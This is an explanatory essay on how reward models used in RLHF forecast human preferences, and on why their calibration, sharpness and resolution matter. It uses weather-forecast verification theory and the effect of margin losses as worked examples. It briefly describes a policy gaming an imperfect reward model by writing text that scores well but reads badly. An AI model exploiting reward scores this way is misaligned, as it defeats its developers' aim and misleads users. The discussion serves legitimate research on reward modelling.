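# Sharpness and calibration in reward models trained to discriminate more

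## How a reward model makes forecasts, and what calibration and sharpness mean

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score meant to predict how well people will like the response. Developers use these scores to train language models, the text-generating systems behind AI assistants, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use human feedback because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can read two answers and pick the better one. The reward model learns from many such choices and can then score text that no person has read.

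The difference between two scores, the reward gap, also works as a forecast. A large gap predicts that nearly everyone will prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of zero predicts an even split. Meteorologists have been grading probability forecasts since at least 1950. By the standards of their field, forecast verification, confident forecasts are useful only if the stated probabilities match what happens. Several recent training methods deliberately widen reward gaps. The wider gaps may reflect more information about what people prefer, or only more confidence. The usual measure of reward models, the share of pairs they rank correctly, cannot distinguish between these two outcomes.

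### From preference pairs to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model write responses, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The language model being trained in this last step is called the policy.

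OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard early example. Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model's 33,000 prompts yielded several times as many comparisons. To build the reward model, the team removed the final layer of a 6-billion-parameter language model, which normally picks the next word, and trained the model to output a single number instead.

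The policy then received prompts, answered them and collected scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. In symbols, training pushed up the average of

r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the policy, π₀ is its starting point and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for people, and a policy that chases its scores too hard ends up writing text that scores well and reads badly.

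Disagreement between people limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Their reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose labels were in the training data, and 69.6% of those made by contractors whose labels were not. These figures don't show whether the models had reached the highest possible accuracy, because similar agreement rates can imply different limits. If people were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, two contractors would agree about 72.6% of the time, and no model could predict their choices more accurately than that. If people instead split 84 to 16 on every pair, the agreement rate would be nearly the same, but a perfect model would be right 84% of the time. Good probability estimates for each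 pair would show which pairs people disagree about, which an average agreement rate cannot do.

### The reward gap as a log-odds forecast

The rule that turns scores into probabilities is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each item i a positive strength sᵢ and sets the chance that i beats j at sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ). Lambert writes each strength as an exponential, sᵢ = exp(rᵢ), so that the score r can take any value, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by exp(rᵢ) then gives

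P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Solving for the gap gives

rᵢ − rⱼ = ln( P / (1 − P) )

which is the logarithm of the odds. So a reward gap is a probability forecast in another unit, and Ouyang and colleagues describe it in just those terms: the difference in rewards "represents the log odds" that a labeler will prefer one response to the other. A gap of 0 means 50%. A gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 1.39 means 80% (odds of four to one), and a gap of 4.16 means 98.5%.

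A reward model's forecast depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no forecast, so the InstructGPT team could shift its scores to make the contractors' own demonstration answers average zero. Multiplying every score by 2 preserves the ranking but changes the forecasts. Odds of four to one become sixteen to one, so a forecast of 80% becomes 94%.

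To train the model, developers minimise a loss over pairs in which a person chose one response and rejected the other:

loss = −ln σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the person chose. It equals 0.69 when the two responses have equal rewards, 0.22 when the chosen response's reward is 1.39 higher, and 0.016 when it is 4.16 higher.

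Suppose a share p of people prefer response 1 to response 2, and let Δ be the reward gap between them. The average loss over many people is −p ln σ(Δ) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(Δ)). Its slope with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p, which is zero only when the forecast σ(Δ) equals the true share p. A wider or narrower gap raises the average loss. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. With enough labels and a flexible enough model, training on the standard loss therefore leads to forecasts that match the true shares.

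On a single recorded comparison, however, p is in effect 1, and the loss keeps falling as long as the gap grows. A model that can memorise its training pairs can therefore keep widening the gaps without any new evidence about people's preferences. Lambert notes that reward models are most commonly trained for only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

### Calibration, sharpness and resolution

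The Brier score is the mean of (f − y)² over a set of pairs, where f is the forecast probability that people prefer the response listed first, and y is 1 if a person did prefer it and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

The Brier score, like the training loss, is strictly proper. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, works through an event whose true probability is 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.210, while an overconfident forecast of 0.9 and a hedged forecast of 0.5 both have an expected score of 0.250. Under the logarithmic loss, the expected scores for forecasts of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5 are 0.611, 0.764 and 0.693, so the overconfident forecast does worse than the hedged one.

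Forecasts are calibrated if, among pairs that share a forecast, the observed frequency matches it. For example, of all pairs where the first response is given a 70% chance of being preferred, it is preferred in 70%. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) gives the standard example of a forecaster who always issues the overall average, which is perfectly calibrated but the same for every case. The expected calibration error (ECE), a common summary of miscalibration, sorts forecasts into bins and averages the absolute difference between each bin's average forecast and observed frequency, weighting bins by size.

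Sharpness is how far the forecasts lie from the uninformative forecast. For pairwise forecasts, a convenient measure is their variance. Computing it doesn't require outcomes, so one could measure a reward model's sharpness before anyone had read the responses.

Resolution uses outcomes to measure how much the observed frequencies differ between groups of cases that received different forecasts. If people prefer the first response 80% of the time in one group and 20% of the time in another, the forecasts have sorted the pairs usefully, whatever probabilities were forecast for each group.

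The meteorologist Allan Murphy tied these quantities together in 1973. Let group k hold a share wₖ of the cases, with forecast fₖ and observed frequency oₖ, and let o be the overall frequency. Within the group, the mean squared error splits into (fₖ − oₖ)² plus oₖ(1 − oₖ), the variance of the outcomes themselves. Averaged over groups, the outcome variance is o(1 − o) minus the variance of the oₖ. Hence

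Brier score = Σ wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

or, in Murphy's terms, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. "Reliability" is an awkward label, since a large value is bad; it is a penalty for miscalibration. Uncertainty belongs to the events, and no forecaster can alter it. Nor is the split peculiar to squared error. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends it from yes-or-no events to outcomes with any finite number of values, for strictly proper scores in general, so the logarithmic loss of reward model training has its own version.

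Sharpness, the variance of the fₖ, does not appear in the formula. Resolution is the variance of the oₖ, so the two are equal when the forecasts are calibrated, meaning every fₖ equals its oₖ. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) states that, under squared error, a calibrated forecaster's loss is the variance of the outcomes minus the variance of the forecasts. For calibrated forecasts of the same outcomes, the loss therefore falls by as much as the forecast variance rises. This is the reasoning behind the meteorologists' rule of maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

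Without calibration, sharpness no longer equals resolution. For example, someone who forecasts 0 or 1 based on a coin toss has the greatest possible sharpness, 0.25, but zero resolution. If the events happen half the time, the reliability penalty is 0.25 and the Brier score is 0.5, twice that of someone who always forecasts 0.5.

This is easy to miss because "sharpness" has several meanings. According to Pohle, it once meant the uncertainty about the outcome that remains after one has seen the forecast, which meteorologists also call refinement, and later narrowed to mean a property of the forecasts alone. *Radar Maxima* (2025), on forecasts of heavy rain, measures sharpness by the standard deviation of the forecast probabilities, which is the square root of the variance used here. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* uses the word for resolution. Roitman treats sharpness, refinement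 and discrimination as synonyms, and illustrates them with a spam filter that gives 500 emails a 95% chance of being spam and another 500 a 5% chance. The actual rates of spam are 80% in the first group and 40% in the second. Roitman calls this filter sharp and highly informative. Its forecasts have a variance of 0.2025, but its resolution is only 0.04, and with a reliability penalty of 0.0725 its Brier score is 0.2725. A filter that gave every email a 60% chance, the overall rate of spam, would have a better (lower) score of 0.24.

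### Three models with the same accuracy

A small example with made-up numbers shows two ways sharpness can exceed resolution. Half of the pairs are clear, meaning 80% of people prefer the better response. The other half are near-ties, on which people split 50-50. The order within each pair is random, so the first response wins half the time overall and the uncertainty term is 0.25.

Model A forecasts the true probabilities. On clear pairs it forecasts 0.8 when the better response comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, and on near-ties it forecasts 0.5. Half of its forecasts are therefore 0.3 away from 0.5 and the rest are exactly 0.5, so its sharpness is ½ × 0.3² = 0.045. Because it is calibrated, its resolution is also 0.045, and its Brier score is 0.25 − 0.045 = 0.205.

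Model B is model A with every reward gap tripled. A gap of 1.386 becomes 4.159, the odds rise from 4:1 to 64:1, and the forecasts on clear pairs become 0.985 and 0.015. The near-ties stay at 0.5 because tripling a gap of zero leaves it at zero. Sharpness rises to 0.117. Resolution is still 0.045 because the groups contain the same pairs and people make the same choices. The reliability penalty is now ½ × (0.985 − 0.8)² = 0.017, which brings the Brier score to 0.222.

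Model C makes the same forecasts as model A on clear pairs, but on near-ties it forecasts 0.8 or 0.2 at random. This could happen if a reward model's scores respond to some feature of the text that people, on average, neither like nor dislike. Every forecast is 0.3 away from 0.5, so sharpness is 0.3² = 0.09. But half of the pairs forecast at 0.8 are near-ties, so people prefer the first response in only 65% of them, and in 35% of the pairs forecast at 0.2. Resolution is therefore 0.15² = 0.0225, and the reliability penalty is also 0.0225. The two cancel, which leaves a Brier score of 0.25, the same as forecasting 0.5 for every pair.

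| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Sharpness | Resolution | Reliability penalty | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: true probabilities | 65% | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| B: all gaps tripled | 65% | 0.117 | 0.045 | 0.017 | 0.222 | 0.205 |
| C: near-ties scored apart at random | 65% | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.25 | 0.2275 |

All three rank 65% of pairs correctly. They get 80% of the clear pairs right and half of the near-ties. Accuracy on the near-ties is the same whether a coin toss decides them, as for A and B, or an arbitrary score does, as for C.

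Models B and C differ in the last column of the table. Recalibration means fitting a simple correction from forecasts to observed frequencies on held-out data. For model B, the correction is to divide every gap by three, which gives back model A. For model C, the best correction is to multiply every gap by about 0.45, so that 0.8 becomes 0.65 and 0.2 becomes 0.35. This removes the reliability penalty and leaves a Brier score of 0.2275. No other correction based only on the forecasts could do better, because it would have to adjust every 0.8 forecast in the same way, whether the pair is clear or a near-tie.

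*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that, for any function applied to a set of forecasts, the expected loss is the distance between the new forecasts and the observed frequencies, plus a remainder that does not depend on the function. Recalibration can bring the distance to zero but cannot change the remainder.

Pohle gives a parallel example in which the forecaster with the much worse raw score has the better information. The outcome is continuous, the sum of a knowable part and an unknowable part, each with variance 1. A forecaster who knows the knowable part and reports it has a mean squared error of 1. One who knows it but reports it with the wrong sign has an error of 5 but the same resolution, and flipping the sign brings the error down to 1. A forecaster who sees the knowable part through noise of variance ½ has an error of only 1.5, but recalibration can lower this no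 further than 1.33.

The results for reward models are similar when the logarithmic loss replaces the Brier score. Model A scores 0.597, model C 0.708 and model B 0.770, so B now looks worse than C, and both look worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, which scores 0.693. Recalibration brings B back to 0.597 and C to 0.647. The scoring rule affects how much stretched gaps worsen the raw score, but under either rule recalibration fully restores B's score and not C's.

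Model B shows scale inflation, which multiplies all reward gaps by the same factor. This raises the model's confidence without changing its ranking of responses, and dividing the rewards by that factor undoes it. Model C makes arbitrary distinctions by giving different rewards to two responses when people don't reliably prefer either one. A method that widens reward gaps may cause either problem or both.

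An evaluator who checked only calibration would miss model C's arbitrary distinctions, because the model has an ECE of zero once recalibrated. Its forecasts of 0.65 are too low for the clear pairs and too high for the near-ties, but these errors cancel when pairs with the same forecast are grouped together. To find the fault, the evaluator has to compare the model's resolution with that of a better model, or separate the near-ties from the clear pairs by other means, such as asking several people about each pair.

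Wider gaps can also reflect a real improvement. Suppose a developer improves the recalibrated model C until it becomes model A. Gaps on clear pairs widen from 0.62 to 1.39, gaps on near-ties shrink from 0.62 to zero, sharpness and resolution both double from 0.0225 to 0.045, and the Brier score falls from 0.2275 to 0.205. Training for discrimination should produce these changes, even though pairwise accuracy is 65% both before and after.

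### Ranking accuracy, sharpness and reward variance

Three different quantities can stand behind the claim that a reward model discriminates well, and they need not move together.

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people chose. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for evaluating reward models that include uncertainty estimates, calls this the win rate and measures calibration separately, using expected calibration error (ECE). Accuracy depends only on the sign of the reward gap, so tripling every gap leaves it unchanged, and a gap of 0.01 in favor of the chosen response counts as much as a gap of 5.

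Sharpness depends on the size of the gap, after the logistic function has turned it into a probability. The order of the responses also matters here, although it doesn't for accuracy. Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first. If every pair is scored in that order, the outcome is always 1, so the uncertainty term is zero and the forecasts have no variation in outcomes to resolve. *RewardUQ* avoids this by evaluating every pair in both orders, with the label reversed. It used this test to compare reward models built on language models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The ECE stayed below 0.1 throughout, but the smaller models' forecasts clustered more closely around 0.5, which shows that models with similar calibration can differ in sharpness.

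Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses that a given policy produces to one prompt. It depends on both the reward model and the policy, and calculating it requires neither human judgments nor the logistic function. The average squared gap between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy is twice the reward variance.

Scale inflation by a factor of three therefore multiplies reward variance by nine. In the worked example, it multiplies sharpness by only 2.6 and does not change accuracy. Sharpness grows less because the logistic function flattens at the ends. When a gap grows from 6 to 12, its square quadruples, but the forecast rises only from 99.8% to just under 100%. Sharpness can also be high while reward variance is low. A reward model can be very sharp on a benchmark that pairs good answers with bad ones, even if the policy's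 own answers to a given prompt are so alike that their scores hardly vary.

Which quantity matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest score uses only the ranking, so inflating the scale doesn't change the choice. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves. Tripling the reward r in the InstructGPT objective is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to keeping r and cutting the penalty β to a third, so an inflated reward model lets the policy move further from its starting point unless the developer raises β. Reward variance also affects how fast the policy learns, which is why some developers try to increase it.

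## The sharpness principle in weather forecasting

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposed that forecasters should make their forecasts as sharp as they can while keeping them calibrated. The paper is about density forecasts, which spread probability over the possible values of a quantity such as temperature or wind speed. A density forecast is sharp if the spread is narrow. Statisticians at the time judged such forecasts mainly by calibration, and the paper opens with a simulation in which a standard calibration check does not distinguish the best possible forecaster from three inferior ones.

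### Four forecasters and one flat histogram

The check relies on the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that a forecast assigned to outcomes no higher than the one that occurred. If a forecaster put a 30% chance on wind speeds of up to 5 metres per second and the wind blew at exactly 5, the PIT value is 0.3. When the forecast distributions are correct, a tenth of the PIT values fall below 0.1, a fifth below 0.2 and so on, so their histogram is flat. The histogram is U-shaped if the forecasts are too narrow, because too many outcomes land in the tails, hump-shaped if they are too wide, and sloped if they are biased.

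Each of the simulation's 10,000 rounds draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Here μ represents the state of the atmosphere, or everything a forecaster could know in advance. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the correct distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, with mean 0 and variance 2. The unfocused forecaster knows μ but centers half of the probability there and the other half one unit higher or lower, depending on a coin toss. Hamill's forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised the example, assigns each forecast to one of three students at random. One student centers the forecast half a unit too high, another centers it half a unit too low, and the third centers it correctly but uses a variance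 of 1.69 instead of 1.

All four histograms are essentially flat. Intervals that should contain 50% or 90% of the outcomes also do so for every forecaster:

| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% / 90% intervals | Average width of 50% / 90% intervals | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% / 90.0% | 1.35 / 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 51.3% / 90.7% | 1.91 / 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
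| Unfocused | 50.1% / 90.1% | 1.52 / 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% / 89.5% | 1.49 / 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the Brier score for the event that the outcome is at most y, integrated over all values of y. Like the logarithmic score, it is proper, and lower values are better. Both scores rank the ideal forecaster first and the climatological forecaster last.

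The climatological forecaster passes any calibration check, including marginal calibration, which compares the average forecast distribution with the distribution of all outcomes. Its forecasts are uninformative because they are the same every day, but the only visible sign of this is that the intervals are about 40% wider than they need to be. The other two forecasters are wrong in every forecast they issue, but the PIT histogram doesn't show this because it pools all the rounds, and the errors cancel out over many rounds. Marginal calibration does catch these two, because their forecasts are too spread out on average.

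### Wind speeds at Stateline

Gneiting and colleagues then applied their approach to the Stateline wind energy centre, on a ridge at the border of Oregon and Washington. They compared three methods for predicting the hourly average wind speed two hours ahead, using 5,136 forecasts from May to November 2003. The persistence method starts from the latest observed speed and adds each of its 19 most recent errors to get a range of possible speeds. The autoregressive method removes the daily cycle, fits a standard time-series model to the site's recent data and gives its forecast as a bell curve. The regime-switching space-time method (RST), which Gneiting had helped to develop, also uses readings from two other weather towers and fits a separate model to each type of weather.

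| Method | Coverage of 50% / 90% intervals | Average width of 50% / 90% intervals (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) | Mean absolute error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% / 89.2% | 2.63 / 7.51 | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% / 90.4% | 2.74 / 6.55 | 1.12 | 1.53 |
| RST | 51.2% / 88.4% | 2.20 / 5.31 | 0.97 | 1.34 |

The persistence method has a flat PIT histogram and good coverage, but the worst score. The autoregressive method scores better even though its humped histogram is a sign of miscalibration. An evaluator who looked only at calibration would have wrongly ranked persistence above the autoregressive method.

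RST's intervals are about 20% shorter than the autoregressive ones. A little of that difference comes from overconfidence, since RST's 90% intervals contain only 88.4% of the outcomes. If the errors are roughly normal, widening the intervals by 5% would correct this and still leave them much shorter than the autoregressive ones. The mean absolute error, the average distance between a single best guess and the outcome, is stronger evidence that RST's forecasts are better informed. Narrowing a bell curve doesn't move its centre, so extra confidence alone could not have cut this error from 1.53 to 1.34. RST also had the lower CRPS in all seven months, which would happen with probability 1/128 if the two methods were equally good.

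### Why calibration comes first

Sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone, so a forecaster can increase it without learning anything. If the ideal forecaster in the simulation halved the width of every 50% interval, the forecasts would be twice as sharp, but only about 26% of outcomes would fall inside the intervals. Calibration also depends on the outcomes, so a forecaster cannot improve it simply by choosing to. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2012) cites a 1998 paper by Murphy and Wilks for the principle that forecasts need to be calibrated before their sharpness is considered.

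A weak calibration check gives little protection, however. Machete describes an example from Gneiting in which the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The forecaster divides that range into, say, ten slices and each time announces one of them at random. These forecasts are far sharper than the true distribution, and nine in ten are wrong. But their average over time is the uniform distribution, so they pass the marginal calibration check. A reward model that randomly gives clearly different scores to nearly tied responses does much the same thing.

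*Radar Maxima* describes the German weather service's forecasts of heavy rain on 27 June 2024. The raw forecasts gave at most a 65% chance of more than 10 mm of rain in an hour at any single point, although radar later showed more than 20 mm in many places. Forecasting rain anywhere in a box of 22 by 22 km rightly raised the probabilities, because the event is broader, but the uncalibrated forecasts also gave high probabilities for many areas that stayed dry. Calibrating them with 13 years of earlier forecasts and radar measurements made them much more selective, with probabilities of up to 100%. The calibrated forecasts still missed the day's most intense rain, on the north German coast, because the underlying weather model had given no sign of it and statistical correction can't add a signal that is missing.

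### Is the principle a theorem?

Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that maximising sharpness subject to calibration is equivalent to issuing ideal forecasts, but they deliberately didn't specify what kind of calibration this requires. They also proposed a weaker version, that no sufficiently calibrated forecaster is sharper than the ideal one. They could prove this version only for forecasters who issue the same distribution every time, and they gave a counterexample in which a forecaster with a flat PIT histogram is sharper than the ideal one.

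Pal (2009), in *On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration*, nevertheless claimed to prove the weak version for forecasters with flat PIT histograms. He left the strong version open, remarking that natural examples are hard to find under this kind of calibration. The proof was wrong, and *Biometrika* printed a correction in *Amendments and Corrections* (Pal, 2010). Machete reproduces a simple counterexample that Pal gave in 2010.

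The example uses exponential distributions, which describe waiting times, on two occasions. With convenient numbers, suppose the forecaster predicts a wait with mean 1 on occasion one and mean ½ on occasion two. The actual outcome is the longer of two independent waits with mean 1 on occasion one, and the shorter of two independent waits with mean ½ on occasion two. The PIT values p therefore concentrate near 1 on occasion one, with density 2p, and near 0 on occasion two, with density 2 − 2p. Pooled, they are exactly uniform. The forecasts have variances of 1 and 0.25, an average of 0.625, while the true distributions have variances of 1.25 and 0.0625, an average of 0.656. The forecaster therefore passes the test and is sharper on average than the truth, despite being wrong on both occasions. Pal's proof treated a PIT value as independent of the occasion it came from, which is false here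 because a high value is more likely to come from occasion one.

Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, found a notion of calibration under which the principle does hold. A forecaster is autocalibrated if, on all the occasions when the forecast is F, the outcomes follow F. In symbols,

F(x) = P(X ≤ x | F)

where X is the outcome. For a yes-or-no event the forecast is a single probability f, and the condition becomes P(X = 1 | f) = f, which is the definition of calibration used for reward models in the previous section.

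Autocalibration prevents errors from cancelling between different forecasts. When the unfocused forecaster splits the probability equally between centres at 1 and 2, the true centre is 1 in 82% of cases, because values of μ near 1 are more common than values near 2. The equal split is therefore wrong, and the forecaster is not autocalibrated. Hamill's forecaster fails more plainly, since every forecast with variance 1.69 is too wide. The climatological forecaster is autocalibrated.

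When an autocalibrated forecaster issues F, the outcomes follow F, so the expected loss can be calculated from F alone. For a yes-or-no event forecast with probability f, the expected squared error is f(1 − f), which is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Under the logarithmic loss, the expected loss is the entropy of F. In both cases it measures how unsharp the forecast is. Averaged over all forecasts, an autocalibrated forecaster's expected loss therefore equals its average lack of sharpness. Under a proper score, the forecaster who makes full and correct use of the available information has the lowest expected loss, so this forecaster is also the sharpest of the autocalibrated ones. Pohle credits Tsyplakov with this proof and derives the same result from the general decomposition of forecast loss.

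In Tsyplakov's proof, the loss function also determines which measure of sharpness to use. Syrjänen (2025), in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, treats the sharpness principle as a central objective of forecasting but lists many rival measures of sharpness, including interval widths, variance and entropy. These measures can rank the same forecasts differently. In the Stateline figures, for example, persistence is sharper than the autoregressive method by the 50% intervals but less sharp by the 90% intervals.

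### The objection that sharpness is superfluous

Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, rejected the argument for a new criterion. They criticized the simulation of four forecasters because its rounds are independent, whereas economists usually forecast series in which today's value depends on yesterday's. They presented a more realistic example, in which existing methods did separate the forecasts. In the working-paper version, they concluded that there is "no need for a subsidiary criterion of sharpness". They relied partly on a stricter PIT test, which requires the PIT values to be independent over time as well as uniform.

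Tsyplakov replied that this test is sufficient only when the series' past values are the only information forecasters have. Even then it can fail in practice. He constructed a series in which each value depends strongly on the one before it, but the function relating them is so complicated that the series looks like noise. A forecaster who issued the same bell curve every day would pass ordinary PIT tests, although someone who knew the function could issue far narrower forecasts that were equally well calibrated. Comparing their average scores would reveal the difference.

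Tests that compare forecasters directly can also require a lot of data. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, simulated one such test for yes-or-no events. The test sorts cases by two forecasters' predictions, using five probability bands for each, and checks whether one forecaster's probabilities are right in all 25 combinations. The forecaster being tested knew the true probabilities but passed in only 11% of runs with 10,000 cases, because some combinations were too rare to give a stable frequency. The pass rate reached 99% only with 5 million cases.

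Tsyplakov largely agreed with the critics on the main point, though. He called a separate criterion of sharpness "somewhat excessive", since a proper score already combines it with calibration, and perfect autocalibration may be impossible to achieve. Pohle adds that forecasters often have to risk some miscalibration to use more information. In his example, a forecaster sees the knowable part of the outcome with added noise. Ignoring this signal gives a mean squared error of 2, and using it uncorrected lowers the error only if the noise has a variance below 1. A rule that applies only to calibrated forecasters does not cover this choice. Pohle therefore replaces sharpness with resolution, although sharpness is easier to compute.

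Sharpness is therefore a diagnostic in reward model evaluation. A proper score determines which of two models forecasts better, and sharpness helps explain the result once calibration is established.

### From wind speeds to preferences

Autocalibration and resolution are hard to estimate for density forecasts of the weather, because each forecast is a whole curve and a forecaster may never issue the same curve twice. They are easier to estimate for pairwise preferences, because each forecast is one number and an evaluator can find many pairs with nearly the same forecast.

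The measures of sharpness also rank forecasts for any single pair in the same order, because each depends only on how far the forecast lies from 50%. Their averages over many pairs can still rank models differently. For example, one model might forecast 70% for every pair's better response, while another forecasts 50% for half of the pairs and 88% for the rest. The first model has a slightly larger average distance from 50% (0.20 against 0.19), but the second has nearly twice the average squared distance (0.072 against 0.040).

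The counterpart of the climatological forecaster is a reward model that gives every response the same score and so forecasts 50% for every pair. This baseline is easier to beat than the one in meteorology, where even a forecast based on long-run records differs between July and January.

A larger difference is that developers can estimate the true probability for a single pair of responses. Gneiting and colleagues note that the true distribution behind a day's weather remains hypothetical, because the day happens only once. Developers can show the same two responses to 50 people, estimate the share who prefer each, and use the result to check a reward model's forecast for that pair, including whether the pair is a near-tie. But the result depends on whom they ask. If 90% of one group prefer a response and 90% of an equally large group prefer the other, the pair is a near-tie in the combined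 population and a clear case within each group. A forecast of 50% is then calibrated, and no model given only the text can do better. A model also given each person's group could be much sharper and still calibrated. How sharp a reward model can be while staying calibrated therefore depends on the population and on what information the model has about its members, and a model calibrated for one set of annotators may be overconfident about another.

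The analogy with weather forecasting fails when developers train a policy on a reward model's scores. Training shifts the responses that the reward model has to judge toward high scores, whereas a wind forecast does not change the wind. The forecasting theory depends on this stability. Marginal calibration presupposes what Gneiting and colleagues call a stable climate, and Pohle assumes that the relation between forecasts and outcomes stays constant over time.

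Hamill's forecaster illustrates the effect of such selection. The students' errors cancel over all rounds, but not over the rounds where the forecast is centred on 2, a high value. The student who aims too high produced 64% of these forecasts and the one who aims too low only 9%, so the outcomes average 1.72 rather than 2. Reinforcement learning selects similarly on a much larger scale, since it favours responses with high scores, and the reward model has overrated a disproportionate number of these. A reward model can therefore be well calibrated on pairs collected before training but overconfident about the responses the policy writes afterwards.

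## Loss functions that demand a larger gap between responses

The plain Bradley-Terry loss already falls as the gap between the preferred and the rejected response grows. Developers who want a stronger push usually subtract a margin m from the gap:

loss = −ln σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m )

With m = 3, the loss for a tie is 3.05, and a gap of 3 still gives a loss of 0.69, the same as a tie under the plain loss. The preferred response therefore has to score about m higher than the other before the loss becomes small. Requiring a minimum gap is still common advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it among its remedies for the weaknesses of the Bradley-Terry model, although the first weakness it lists is that the model cannot represent two equally good responses.

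### What a fixed margin does to the forecasts

Suppose m is the same for every pair, and a share q of people prefer response A to response B. Let Δ be A's reward minus B's. The average loss over many people is

−q ln σ(Δ − m) − (1 − q) ln σ(−Δ − m)

Its slope is zero when the pull from A's supporters balances the pull from B's:

q · σ(m − Δ) = (1 − q) · σ(m + Δ)

Writing x for exp(Δ) and rearranging gives

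(1 − q)x² − (2q − 1)eᵐx − q = 0

This equation has one positive root. At m = 0 the root is x = q/(1 − q), the true odds, so the forecast is calibrated. With a positive margin, the forecasts σ(Δ) are too confident:

| Share who prefer A | Forecast at m = 0 | Forecast at m = 1 | Forecast at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 51.9% | 60.1% |
| 60% | 60% | 67.5% | 91.1% |
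| 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 98.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 95.7% | 99.4% |

A margin is worse than uniform scale inflation because it stretches the gaps between rewards unevenly, so no single scaling factor can undo it. A margin of 3 multiplies the gap by 2.3 when 90% of people prefer the same response, by 5.7 when 60% do, and by more than 10 when people are almost evenly split.

Defenders of margins can reply that an evaluator who knows m can allow for it when reading off the probability. For a fixed margin this is true of any pair considered alone. Solving the balance condition for q gives

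q = σ(m + Δ) / ( σ(m + Δ) + σ(m − Δ) )

which turns a gap of 2.32 at m = 3 back into 60%. (Simply subtracting m from the gap would give 34%.) But a constant carries no information about any pair, so the extra width is only confidence.

The correction also becomes inexact when responses appear in several pairs. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. The Bradley-Terry model then implies that 69% prefer A to C. At m = 3, the gaps that minimize the loss are 2.32, 2.32 and 3.23. But the first two add up to 4.64, so no set of three scores can produce all three gaps. In reinforcement learning, the policy receives the raw rewards, so it trains on the inflated gaps even if an evaluator corrects them later.

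If two responses are exactly tied, the best gap between their scores is zero for every margin m, so a fixed margin doesn't create arbitrary distinctions by itself. Such distinctions also require a single label per pair, as in most preference datasets, and a model flexible enough to fit that label. With a single label, even the plain loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and adding a margin pushes the scores apart harder. At a gap of 2, the loss with m = 3 pushes with a strength of 0.73, about six times the plain loss's 0.12, in whichever direction one annotator happened to choose, even when the responses are nearly tied.

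### Margins graded by strength of preference

A margin can vary with how strongly people prefer the chosen response. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its openly released chat models, introduced a margin of this kind. Annotators marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure), and Meta set larger margins for stronger ratings.

The ratings track how predictable people's choices are. Meta's final reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in its own test set, but on only 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones. The size of the margin mattered little for accuracy. Overall, a version with large margins scored 62.9% and one with small margins scored 63.0%. On the negligible pairs, the large margins did slightly worse, at 54.3% against 55.0%. Meta reported that margins helped mainly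 on pairs that were already easy to separate.

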